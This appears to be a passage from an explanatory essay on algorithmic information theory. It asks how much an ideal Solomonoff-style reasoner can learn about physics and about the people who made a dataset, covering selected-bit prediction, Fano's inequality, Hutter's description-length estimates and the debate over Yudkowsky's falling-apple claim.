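So far μ has described every symbol, but a reasoner may want to know about only a few of them. For example, someone who wanted to learn about the people who compiled a physics table would care about the entries their habits affected. The other entries might follow rules far more complicated than those habits, or no computable rule at all.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied this problem, using the sequence of repeated bits described earlier as their main example. The repetition is easy to notice, but the standard proofs do not cover it because there may be no computable environment that produces the whole sequence. The question had been open for six years.

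M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one, which rarely matters elsewhere but affects the answer here. They fall short because some programs print the data so far and then halt or run for ever without printing more. The missing probability is the probability M gives to the sequence ending at that point. The normalised mixture removes it by dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum.

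Lattimore and colleagues represented the pattern as a computable function that reads the past and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They proved that if the function predicts infinitely often and is never wrong, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the bits the function predicts tends to 1. The other bits can be anything, even bits chosen by an adversary. The function must either predict or abstain on every opening of the actual sequence, but it need not return anything on other pasts. For example, if a sequence lists programs that all halt, each followed by the first bit of its output, the normalised mixture will learn to predict those output bits.

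The proof looks at the programs that agree with the data x and then print a wrong selected bit. The pattern function can detect this first mistake, so one can cut each of these programs off there and treat it as a program that prints a finite string and stops. This limits their combined weight to about 2^(−K(x)). The probability of a wrong selected bit is therefore, up to a factor that depends on the pattern,

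2^(−K(x)) / M(x)

The numerator reflects explanations that print exactly x and halt, and the denominator reflects all explanations whose output begins with x. The ratio tends to zero along any infinite sequence. For a run of n ones, it reduces to the earlier formula, 2^(−K(n)), which peaks at magic numbers. In a sequence with arbitrary bits, the ratio can rise again whenever the data so far have an unusually short complete description.

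The unnormalised mixture M can fail to converge. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, yet M's probability for the second bit of a pair does not tend to 1. They chose the first bit of each pair so that M repeatedly assigns a large probability to the sequence ending. This lowers the correct bit's probability without raising the wrong bit's. The correct bit's probability stays above a fixed positive constant and the wrong bit's tends to zero, so someone who bets on the likelier value for the second bit will still eventually be right every time.

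These results concern the limit and give no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the errors on the selected bits add up to at most a multiple of K(f), where f is the pattern function. Their proof relied on an unpublished result that four other mathematicians had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of that result, and instead analysed the problem as a game between two players who distribute probability over a tree of possible sequences. This gave them explicit limits for the normalised mixture.

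Their answer to the question is no. Even for the pattern in which every second bit is 0, there are infinitely many lengths N for which some sequence makes the errors on the selected bits add up to at least a constant times

log N / (log log N)²

This expression has no upper limit, although it grows extremely slowly. For a trillion bits, with logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.4.

For a pattern that a program of k bits can check, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the squared errors have a finite sum, at most on the order of k⁴ × 4^k. With k = 20, 4^k alone is about a trillion, whereas Solomonoff's theorem would limit the total error to about 14 on a wholly computable sequence with a 20-bit program. In Solomonoff's proof, the small weight of the true environment enters through its logarithm and contributes K(μ) bits over the whole sequence. The proof for selected bits compares M with a predictor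 built for the pattern, whose small weight enters as a factor of about 2^k at each selected step. Nobody knows whether the true worst case is this bad. Bauwens and Kuznetsov leave open whether a limit polynomial in k holds for all patterns.

They do prove a polynomial limit on the errors in *online classification*, where a reasoner predicts the label of each input in turn and then sees the correct label. Their example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complicated. If a program of k bits computes the labels within some fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most the order of k³ × (log k)⁴, whatever the inputs are.

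Classification is easier because every candidate rule has to give an answer at the same points. At each label, one can follow the majority of the surviving rules, so each mistake removes at least half of them, as in the halving argument. General patterns may abstain at different points, which makes such a vote impossible. Still, the plain errors in classification can add up without limit, even when the correct label is always 0.

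The remaining difficulty disappears if the predictor does not predict the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a mixture over programs that take the inputs as given and output only labels. If the labelling rule has a self-delimiting program of k bits, the mixture's unsquared errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. Chernov and colleagues had also noted that Solomonoff's bound carries over unchanged when every explanation is conditioned on the inputs.

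| What the reasoner predicts | Sum of squared errors on the bits of interest | Sum of plain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a computable sequence, k-bit program | at most k ln 2 | at most k ln 2 |
| Bits fixed by a k-bit pattern, others arbitrary | at most the order of k⁴ × 4^k | can grow without limit |
| Inputs and labels, k-bit rule with a time limit | at most the order of k³ × (log k)⁴ | can grow without limit |
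| Labels only, inputs taken as given, k-bit rule | at most k ln 2 | at most k ln 2 |

*Limits for the normalised mixture in the first three rows and for the labels-only mixture in the last, leaving out additive constants.*

To use the labels-only mixture, someone must first mark which symbols are inputs and which are labels. A raw data stream has no such marks, so if a fact affects only scattered symbols, the reasoner also has to learn which symbols those are.

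## What no reasoner can extract from the data

The bounds on M's errors are all upper bounds, and M may make far fewer errors than they allow, as it does when the environment keeps repeating one complicated picture. They therefore cannot show how much evidence a reasoner needs before it knows something, or whether its data contain that much. Those questions require lower bounds. Some follow from the prior odds, and others from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure how much one thing can reveal about another.

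### A fact needs less evidence than an environment

K(μ) is the length of a description of the whole environment, but someone who wants to know one thing about the environment rarely needs the whole description. An environment here is a complete process, including any parts that never affect the data. A fact corresponds to the set of all environments in which it holds. For example, the set for "the people who compiled this table counted in tens" includes every environment that contains such people, whatever else is true there. A fact's prior probability is the total weight of the environments in its set divided by the total weight of all environments.

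By Bayes' rule, the evidence that brings a fact F to even odds is the logarithm of the prior odds against it:

log₂(P(not F) / P(F))

If the environments in which F holds have one eighth of the total weight, the odds against F are 7:1, and 2.8 bits of evidence are enough to make them even. If those environments have more than half the weight, F is more likely than not before any data arrive. A fact can also have a fairly high prior even if every environment in which it holds is complicated, because their weights add up. A million environments of 30 bits each weigh about as much together as a single environment of 10 bits.

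For a true fact, the number of bits cannot exceed K(μ), because μ is in the set of environments where the fact holds and contributes a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) by itself. The number is often far smaller. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, a true fact with a prior of one in a million needs only about 20 bits.

In the earlier example with four explanations, the reasoner learns a fact about the environment before it learns the environment itself. "Prints 1 for ever" began with a weight of 8, "alternates 1 and 0" with 4, the fair coin with 2 and "repeats 101", the true explanation, with 1. The fact is that the sequence repeats a block containing both symbols. This holds under both the alternating program and "repeats 101", so its odds start at 5:10, and the reasoner needs one bit of evidence to make them even. The odds of "repeats 101" start at 1:14, so the reasoner needs 3.8 bits. After the first two observations,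 a 1 and a 0, the four weights are 0, 4, 0.5 and 1. The fact now has a probability of 91%, and the true explanation has a probability of 18%.

### The least data that can identify an environment

A minimum for the whole environment follows from the way the mixture works. One of the processes in M chooses every symbol at random with equal probabilities. Its description is short, so its weight is some constant c that does not depend on the data. If the alphabet has A symbols, this process gives every string of n symbols a probability of 1/Aⁿ, and M must give it at least a fixed fraction of that:

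M(x) ≥ c / Aⁿ

In the earlier formula for μ's posterior weight, 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) / M(x), the factor μ(x) is at most 1, so the posterior is at most 2^(−K(μ)) × Aⁿ / c. It can reach one half only if

n log₂ A ≥ K(μ) − 1 − log₂(1/c)

Ignoring the constant, μ needs at least K(μ) / log₂ A symbols to reach even odds. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, that is about 1,000 binary symbols, or 125 symbols from an alphabet of 256. In the repeated-picture example of Chernov and colleagues, each symbol is a whole picture, so a single observation can be enough.

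Randomness in the data raises the minimum number of observations. Suppose a complicated rule determines a bit at each step, and noise flips it 10% of the time. A typical string of n bits then has a probability of about 2^(−0.47n) under μ, so each observation adds at most 0.53 bits of evidence for μ on average. If K(μ) is 1,000, the minimum rises from about 1,000 observations to about 1,900.

Many environments need far more data than this. The earlier run of a million zeros, for example, gives no sign of the coming switch to ones. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, study how many observations it takes to identify the process that generates the data. They compare this to recognising a person from a portrait, where one good portrait of a familiar face is usually enough but a blurred or partial one may not be.

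A single fact could need much less. A fact with odds of a million to one against it needs 20 bits of evidence, and three bytes can carry 24. Whether a dataset carries those particular bits depends on how strongly it is connected to the fact.

### Mutual information

Information theory measures that connection as a reduction in uncertainty. The *entropy* H(F) of an unknown F is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. For 1,024 equally likely values it is 10 bits. H(F|D) is the entropy that remains, on average, once someone knows the data D. The *mutual information* is the difference:

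I(F;D) = H(F) − H(F|D)

Suppose the makers of a technical table have either ten fingers or eight, and the table uses either base ten or base eight.

| | Table in base ten | Table in base eight |
|---|---|---|
| Makers have ten fingers | 40% | 10% |
| Makers have eight fingers | 10% | 40% |

Before seeing the table, a reasoner considers eight and ten fingers equally likely, so its uncertainty is one bit. A table in base ten raises the probability of ten fingers to 80%, and a table in base eight does the same for eight fingers. Either table leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the base and the number of fingers is 0.28 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so a photograph of the makers' hands would also provide 0.28 bits about the base of their table.

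These bits differ from bits of evidence. A table in base ten is four times as probable if its makers have ten fingers than if they have eight, so it provides two bits of evidence for ten fingers. For a reasoner starting from even odds, it removes only 0.28 bits of uncertainty, because a reasoner that is 80% sure is still quite uncertain. The difference can be even larger for improbable facts. If a fact has a prior probability of one in 1,024, there are only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether it is true, since the answer is nearly always no. But if it is true, a reasoner needs ten bits of evidence to reach even odds.

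Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, so a particular observation can still increase uncertainty. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give an example that works like this one about a lamp. The lamp is always on when its circuit is sound and on half the time when the circuit has a fault, which happens one time in a hundred. Someone who doesn't know whether the circuit is sound is 99.5% sure that the lamp is on. If they learn that there is a fault, they are only 50% sure. Averaged over both possible reports, uncertainty about the lamp still falls, from 0.045 bits to 0.01.

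### Processing cannot add information

A reasoner computes some result R from the data D. It may use any method and toss as many coins as it likes, provided that the coins have no connection with the fact F. The *data processing inequality* then limits what the result can reveal about the fact:

I(F;R) ≤ I(F;D)

The proof starts with the pair of D and R. R depends only on D and on coins unrelated to F, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about F from R. The pair therefore carries exactly I(F;D) of information about F. Discarding D from the pair cannot increase that information, so R alone carries at most I(F;D).

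Grünwald and Vitányi explain the inequality by noting that processing can either rename the possible values of the data, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, or merge them, which can only reduce it. Translating the example's table into French is a renaming, so the table still provides 0.28 bits about the makers' fingers. Rewriting every number in binary merges the two columns. If the table has no other sign of its original base, it then provides no information about fingers, and no later processing can restore it.

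The inequality applies to M as much as to a human expert, but D has to include everything the reasoner was given. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts background information together with the observations. A reasoner that already has an anatomy textbook can learn things about hands from a table that a reasoner without the textbook cannot. The same paper cautions that the inequality does not rank methods. Two learners with the same data have the same upper limit on what they can extract, but one may come much closer to it.

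### From missing information to wrong answers

An inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s sets a minimum error rate for a reasoner with incomplete information. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. If the data contain 4 bits of information about the right answer, 6 bits of uncertainty remain, and the inequality implies that the reasoner's best guess will be wrong at least half the time.

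Now imagine describing the right answer to someone who knows the guess. First state whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit on average with an efficient code. If it is wrong, state which of the other 1,023 answers is right, which takes just under 10 bits. The average length of the description is at most 1 + 10e bits. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits on average than the uncertainty it has to resolve, so

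1 + 10e ≥ 6

and e is at least one half. For N equally likely answers and I bits of information, the same argument gives

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

With one bit of information about the 1,024 answers, any reasoner is wrong at least 80% of the time, and with eight bits, at least 10% of the time.

The actual error rate depends on the form the information takes. Data that indicate the right answer half the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, contain almost exactly 4 bits, and a reasoner that repeats the indicated answer is wrong half the time. Data that narrow the 1,024 answers to 64 equally likely ones also contain 4 bits, but any guess is then wrong 98% of the time. For the table of fingers and bases, a slightly sharper version of the inequality gives a minimum error of 20%. A reasoner that assumes the number of fingers equals the base achieves this minimum, so a more sophisticated method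 could not do better.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the inequality as the oldest tool for proving that no algorithm can do a task, and arguably still the most versatile. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends it to estimates that need only fall within a chosen distance of the truth. Suppose the 1,024 answers are positions on a scale, and a guess counts as right if it is within 8 positions. A successful guess then leaves up to 17 candidates, which would take another 4.1 bits to tell apart. Because the reasoner no longer needs those 4.1 bits, the same 4 bits of information give a minimum error of about 15%, down from 50%.

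### Conservation of information for single objects

Mutual information depends on a probability distribution over possible facts and possible data, but there is one human species and no agreed distribution over the species that might have existed instead. Kolmogorov raised a similar difficulty about literature, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote. He thought the probabilistic definition of information suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he could not see how to apply it to a novel. Kolmogorov complexity avoids the difficulty because it applies to a single object.

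The *algorithmic mutual information* of two objects x and y is the number of bits that one saves by describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. Take two files of 1,000 random bits each that share their first 300 bits and nothing else. Separate descriptions take 2,000 bits and a joint one takes 1,700, so the algorithmic mutual information is 300 bits. Up to a constant, it also equals the number of bits by which the shortest program for x shortens the description of y. Kolmogorov's example was a map, which contains a good deal of information about a region although the fine structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the fine structure of the ground. If some computable distribution does produce x and y, Grünwald and Vitányi show that the average algorithmic mutual information matches Shannon's measure to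 within about twice the complexity of the distribution.

Levin proved that processing cannot increase this quantity either, apart from a small allowance. Suppose a program q computes z from x. Then, up to a constant,

I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q)

The proof runs two programs in sequence. The first, q, produces z from x, and the second is the shortest program that produces y from z. Together they produce y from x, so a description of y given x needs at most K(q) more bits than a description of y given z. (Strictly, each program receives the shortest program for x or z instead of the object itself.) So x shortens the description of y by at least as much as z does, minus K(q) bits. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, compares trying to get around the limit to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

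Random processing can increase the information by luck, but the probability of gaining d bits is at most about 2^(−d). A reasoner that writes down ten random bits will match a ten-bit fact roughly once in 1,024 tries, and it will have no way to tell when it has.

Knowledge that designers build into a system counts towards K(q), because a program that contains 500 bits of information about people is at least about 500 bits long.

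Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the same idea to predictors that compete with Solomonoff induction. Their ideal reasoner can freely look up everything already available to the people who build the system. They prove that a rival's total logarithmic loss can be lower than the ideal reasoner's by at most the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the reasoner could not look up, plus a constant. They also prove that a procedure for inventing rivals, randomized or not, cannot be expected to put more such information into them than the length of its own new code. A rival that wins by 500 bits must therefore have received about 500 bits of information about the data from outside, or had very unusual luck.

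Under these theorems, anything that a short program can compute from the data counts as already present in it, however long the computation takes. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a learner with infinite computing power and only the information available in 1960 might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. They think the learner could not have derived later trends in art, culture and politics, because some of those are unpredictable in principle.

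A large body of text can also contain almost no information. Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, for example, holds every possible book of 410 pages, including an accurate account of any person's life. A short program can print the entire library, but directions to a particular book are about as long as the book itself. Someone looking for the accurate biography would have to know nearly all of it already to find it.

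### Worlds that produce the same data

The limits are most severe when two possibilities predict exactly the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with an unknown function that assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say what it assigns to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they split equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which makes the answer 0. But the function

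x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with numbers that wrap around to 0 after 18, fits just as well and gives 9. A learner that began with equal probabilities for all functions would still give each answer a probability of 1/19. Any preference for 0 comes from the prior. Experience with earlier functions cannot justify the preference by itself either, because the learner must still assume that the next function will resemble them.

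The same ambiguity occurs in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. They propose asking what the ideal reasoner would infer from the same pictures. If the reasoner would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm may help. If it would make the same mistake, the pictures lack information the classifier needs, and the developers have to supply it. When every water bird in the collection appears in front of water, the rules "water bird" and "water behind the bird" give identical labels, so more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule is correct.

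Now consider two worlds, A and B, that contain different people but produce identical technical data. Each observation is equally probable in both, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 and provides no evidence. After any amount of data x, their odds are the prior odds:

P(A|x) / P(B|x) = 2^(K(B) − K(A))

The table's makers, for example, may have ten fingers or eight. A table in base ten rules out the base-eight worlds and raises the odds of ten fingers from 1:1 to 4:1. The table shows no hands, so it shifts the odds only because the prior connected fingers with bases. The new odds are the prior odds between the two remaining worlds. If the rest of the data are the same whether the makers have ten fingers or eight, the odds are still 4:1 after a trillion further entries. If a few entries did differ slightly between these worlds, they would together provide a few bits of evidence, and the odds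 would then stop moving again.

The reasoner may still be confident. If A's description is 20 bits shorter than B's, the reasoner will always consider A about a million times more probable. That confidence depends entirely on the assumption that shorter descriptions are more probable, and on the computer used to measure their length. A different computer can lengthen one description and shorten the other, within limits set by the interpreters' lengths, so a 20-bit advantage may become a disadvantage. Enough evidence would eventually outweigh the choice of computer if A and B predicted different data, but they predict the same data, so that choice can permanently determine which people the reasoner believes in.

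## Counting the bits from physical law to facts about people

When two worlds produce identical data, an ideal reasoner can choose between them only by comparing the lengths of their descriptions. What that choice implies about people depends on what a description contains and which parts of it are long.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides the description between two programs. The first, q, generates the whole history of a universe as one long string, like a detailed film of everything that ever happens. The second, s, reads that string and extracts what one particular observer sees. The best explanation is the pair that reproduces the observer's data and has the smallest combined length:

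Length(q) + Length(s)

The first program contains the laws of physics and the initial conditions. The second, s, has to specify where the observer is and how events there turn into data. If the observer is a video camera, for example, s includes the direction the camera points, how its sensor responds to light and the order in which it records the pixels. The rules for turning physical events into data are called *bridge rules*. Many events in modern physics are random, so a complete description also needs a record of their outcomes. The description has three parts: laws, location (which place and which history) and bridge rules.

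### Laws

Hutter estimates that the known laws of physics would fill about three pages: one for the equations and their constants, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics. A program that simulated the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectures that the shortest such program might be only a tenth as long, and calls both numbers a rule-of-thumb guess. Chemistry, biology and everything else would follow from running the program, so they would not make it longer.

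Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh counted far fewer bits in *Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it*. Before physicists had found the Higgs boson, they estimated that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, contains about 200 bits, and that gravity adds about ten more. They counted only what the theories leave unexplained. For instance, space has three dimensions and time has one. This is one of nine possible combinations with at most four dimensions in total, so it counts as about three bits. A measured constant k with an uncertainty of Δk counts as log₂(k/Δk) bits, so the total rises as measurements improve. The masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives account for more than 50 bits.

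The count leaves out the concepts needed to state the theory. Nielsen and colleagues note that anyone explaining the Standard Model to an alien would first have to teach general physics, which would take a huge amount of information. Hutter's program has to include those concepts, which is largely why his estimate is so much higher.

Nobody can settle the matter by calculating the shortest program, because the shortest description of a set of physical laws is in general uncomputable, as *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) explains. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest description of any number. A second program, l bits long, could use it to find and print the smallest number whose shortest description is longer than l bits. But the second program would then describe that number in l bits, which is a contradiction. A working program for the laws would set an upper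 limit on their complexity, though nobody has written one.

### Location and history

Short laws are of little use if the observer's location takes too many bits to specify. In Hutter's example, which is similar to the Library of Babel, a tiny program prints the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A complete record of our universe occurs somewhere in the output, but specifying where takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the program explains nothing about our universe.

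Finding a place within our own universe takes far fewer bits. Hutter sorts the stars by formation date and assumes that about 3 × 10²² have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes three more, and one person among seven billion takes another 33. The total is 111 bits, less than a thousandth of his 160,000 bits for the laws. Replacing the Earth-centred model with a Sun-centred one added the three bits that specify our planet, but made the description of the planets' motions much simpler.

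But the program needs a particular history before it can list the stars. A probabilistic theory assigns each possible history a probability P, and specifying the one that happened adds log₂(1/P) bits. Hutter calls these extra bits "huge". An event with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, so 160,000 such events add as many bits as all the physical laws in Hutter's estimate. A random mutation in an early ancestor of humans could be one such event.

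The history would have a short description if the apparent randomness came from a short program, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued it does. Hutter illustrates this with the digits 110010010000111111011, which look like coin tosses but begin the binary expansion of π. The coin-toss explanation needs one more bit for every digit, while the program for π stays the same length. Physicists have not found such a program for quantum events, but if they did, they could predict every one of them.

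A reasoner that is only comparing two physical theories can usually ignore the bits needed to specify the outcomes of chance events. If both theories assign the same probabilities to those outcomes, specifying them adds the same number of bits to each theory, and the odds between them do not change. But many facts about people are outcomes of such events, so a reasoner cannot derive them from the laws.

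### Bridge rules

Hutter gives no estimate for the length of the bridge rules, but he shows how they can affect the choice of laws. Astronomical tables from around 1600 list the positions of planets as seen from the Earth. An Earth-centred model describes these positions more or less directly, while a Sun-centred model needs longer bridge rules to convert its predictions to the Earth's point of view. If the two models fit the tables equally well, the Sun-centred model is the better explanation only if its laws save more bits than the conversion adds. An ideal reasoner could therefore prefer more complicated laws because they need shorter bridge rules.

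Bridge rules also include the layout of the data, and researchers have tested whether a reader can recover a layout without instructions. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) proposes arranging a message in many different ways and looking for unusually simple arrangements. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026) tests such a measure on the Arecibo message, a picture of 1,679 bits that astronomers broadcast into space in 1974. The researchers tried every row width from 10 to 100. After they adjusted for the shape of the grid, the measure gave the intended width of 23. They examined this adjustment only after an exploratory scan, and without it the measure gave 11. Recovery also became less reliable when they flipped some of the bits.

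### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes this kind of decoding much further. In the story, the average IQ is 140 by our standards, and one night the stars begin to flicker. Every 1.005 seconds, as seen from Earth, one star becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people record the changes as bits.

The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are very similar. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence starts to approximately repeat. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the groups appear to form a grid with rows of 512 groups. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and contains 512 × 256 × 32, or 4,194,304, bits.

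Scientists spend the next ten years studying this single grid. Two theories survive: that the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the known data, the scientists show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

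The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of the automaton. The third, which arrives another ten years later, provides the first information about how the movements change, and the scientists have to revise their physics substantially. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis compared with Newtonian mechanics. It might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than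 half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this limit is far above what the scientists in his story achieve.

The story inspired a real puzzle. In *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022), readers of an internet forum received an unlabelled binary file and had two weeks to work out what had produced it. According to *Alien message contest solution*, they found the program in two days. One reader complained that the encoding was trivial, because the file consisted of ordinary floating-point numbers, a standard computer format for decimals. Unlike the scientists in the story, the solvers already knew that format, so they started with a large part of the bridge rules.

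### What three frames of a falling apple show

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal challenged the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In the post, titotal takes the claim to mean that the frames would make these theories likely, since merely writing down the equations would not count as deducing them, and grants that the superintelligence can work out the image format.

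According to titotal, the first frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. The second could reveal a solid, three-dimensional object if the apple has turned slightly. Points near the apple's centre will then have moved further across the picture than points near its edge, and some marks will have disappeared on one side while new ones appeared on the other. The third frame gives the first information about acceleration, but it cannot establish that the acceleration is constant, because any three heights recorded at equal time intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly. With a single apple, a reasoner needs a fourth frame to test that. After about twenty frames, another one adds very little.

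Constant acceleration is still far from Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. On its own, this would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. The post's figure is about a tenth of that because its calculation does not divide by the apple's mass. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed purpose-built equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

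The frames also fit several rival laws. The camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on every object. Objects might have a hidden property, like charge, that draws them to the ground, or they might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen planet about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in the picture.

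Even a reasoner that assumed such a planet could not tell how its pull varies with distance. Over one metre of height near the Earth's surface, an inverse-square force weakens by about three parts in ten million and an inverse-cube force by about five. A webcam can't detect either change. The differences between Newton's theory and general relativity are also far too small to see in the apple's fall. Astronomers found one of them in the orbit of Mercury, where it amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century.

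At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and that the programs that made them contain neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. An animator can make an apple fall by giving it a constant downward acceleration, or by choosing its position in each frame.

### How much of the claim survives

Readers who defended the claim argued that general relativity or quantum theory might take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes, so the data would seem to be more than enough. They also argued that an animator avoids general relativity to make a program run quickly, whereas the ideal reasoner's prior depends only on the program's length. Newton's equations look shorter partly because we take flat space for granted and leave it out of the count.

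Others replied that bridge rules make up most of the description. To explain the frames with Newtonian gravity, the reasoner must also infer a camera, a photograph, an Earth-sized planet and the apples that grow there. Describing these may take far more bits than describing the law of gravity, and the reasoner might prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules, as in the astronomical example. The defenders answered that even a thousand components, each as long as Newtonian physics, could fit into a few megabytes.

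Taken literally, the claim that general relativity would be under consideration is true but weak, because the universal mixture M gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start. If general relativity and Newton's theory predict the same three frames, the frames cannot be evidence for general relativity over Newton's, but Yudkowsky did not claim they would be.

Comparing the size of a theory with the size of an image doesn't settle whether the image is enough evidence for the theory. A megabyte is about eight million bits, fifty times Hutter's estimate for the laws, but most of those bits may be noise or repetition. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the world. To be preferred, the explanation based on physics must also produce the frames from laws, history and bridge rules in fewer bits than an explanation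 that describes the apple's shape, colours and constant acceleration directly. No one has calculated the length of either explanation.

The simulated apple does not prove that the inference is impossible either. Although its code contains no gravity, people who live in a world with gravity designed it to look like a real apple. An explanation that started with physics and led to people and their computers might be shorter than a direct description of the picture, because the shape of an apple would follow from the same laws as everything else. Nobody knows whether it would be shorter. If it were, the reasoner would learn about the people who made the picture along with the physics.

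### A ladder of human facts

To calculate how much evidence a fact about people requires, we need its prior odds. Nobody can compute these odds from M, so the table uses simple assumptions. The data are technical tables. The last column shows whether a fact follows from physical law plus selection or depends on historical accident. Selection here means ruling out worlds that don't produce the observed data.

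| Fact | Assumed starting point | Evidence needed for even odds | What the fact depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data had makers | One chance in a million | 20 bits | Law plus selection |
| The makers write numbers in base ten | Bases 2 to 20 equally likely | 4.2 bits | Accident |
| The makers' height is within a factor of four of a particular length | Each doubling from 1 mm to 1 km equally likely | 2 bits | Partly law, partly accident |
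| The compiler is one particular person | 8.2 billion people equally likely | 33 bits | Accident |

*The numbers for base, height and identity assume that the makers exist.*

In a physical world, almost nothing except a maker would write out a table of particle masses, so a reasoner that concludes the table comes from such a world can be almost certain that it had makers. But M also includes programs that print tables without simulating a world. A list of prime numbers is poor evidence for makers because a very short program can print it.

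The makers' habits provide better evidence. Suppose people end a table at a multiple of ten entries 90% of the time, while a process without makers does so 10% of the time. Each such table then gives a likelihood ratio of 9:1 in favor of makers, or 3.2 bits. Seven such tables give 22 bits, enough to overcome odds of a million to one against makers.

A rival explanation without makers could add a rule that tables end at multiples of ten. If the rule took 10 bits to describe, it would make the rival 10 bits longer however many tables followed the pattern, so a thousand more examples would not rule the rival out. The explanation with makers gains a lasting advantage when the data show many different habits, because the rival needs a separate rule for each.

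**Counting base.** An ideal reasoner can infer the base directly from the digits in ordinary written numbers. If the makers used base twelve and all twelve digits were equally common, a string of n digits would contain only the first ten with probability (10/12)ⁿ. Each digit therefore gives about 0.26 bits of evidence for base ten over base twelve, and a hundred digits give 26 bits. A hundred digits give 14 bits for base ten over base eleven. Bases below ten are impossible once ten different digits have appeared.

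Converting the numbers to binary removes these digits, but rounding can still reveal the base. Suppose a table lists fractions between 0 and 1, each stored to 20 binary places. Each entry has about a million possible values, of which only about a thousand are the closest match to a number with three decimal places. If the makers rounded to three decimal places, every entry is one of that thousand, compared with about one entry in a thousand if they didn't round. Each entry therefore supplies about ten bits of evidence for decimal rounding over no rounding.

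No physical law requires base ten. The Babylonians had ten fingers too, but they wrote numbers in base sixty, which is outside the assumed range of bases. Extending the range to include sixty raises the evidence needed from 4.2 bits to 5.9.

**Size.** Physics gives some information about size, since a thinking creature needs a great many molecules and a very large land animal cannot support its own weight. The rest has to come from the data. If a table gives the radius of a hydrogen atom as 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ units, anyone who knows the physics of hydrogen can work out the length of the unit. Suppose makers choose a main unit of length within a factor of four of their own height 60% of the time, and otherwise choose any length in the assumed range. The probability that their height is within a factor of four of the unit then rises from 20% to 68%. This is 3.1 bits of evidence, more than the two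 bits needed to reach even odds.

The assumed connection between body and unit could easily be wrong. The French scientists who introduced the metre defined it as a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the reasoner would have to allow for such choices.

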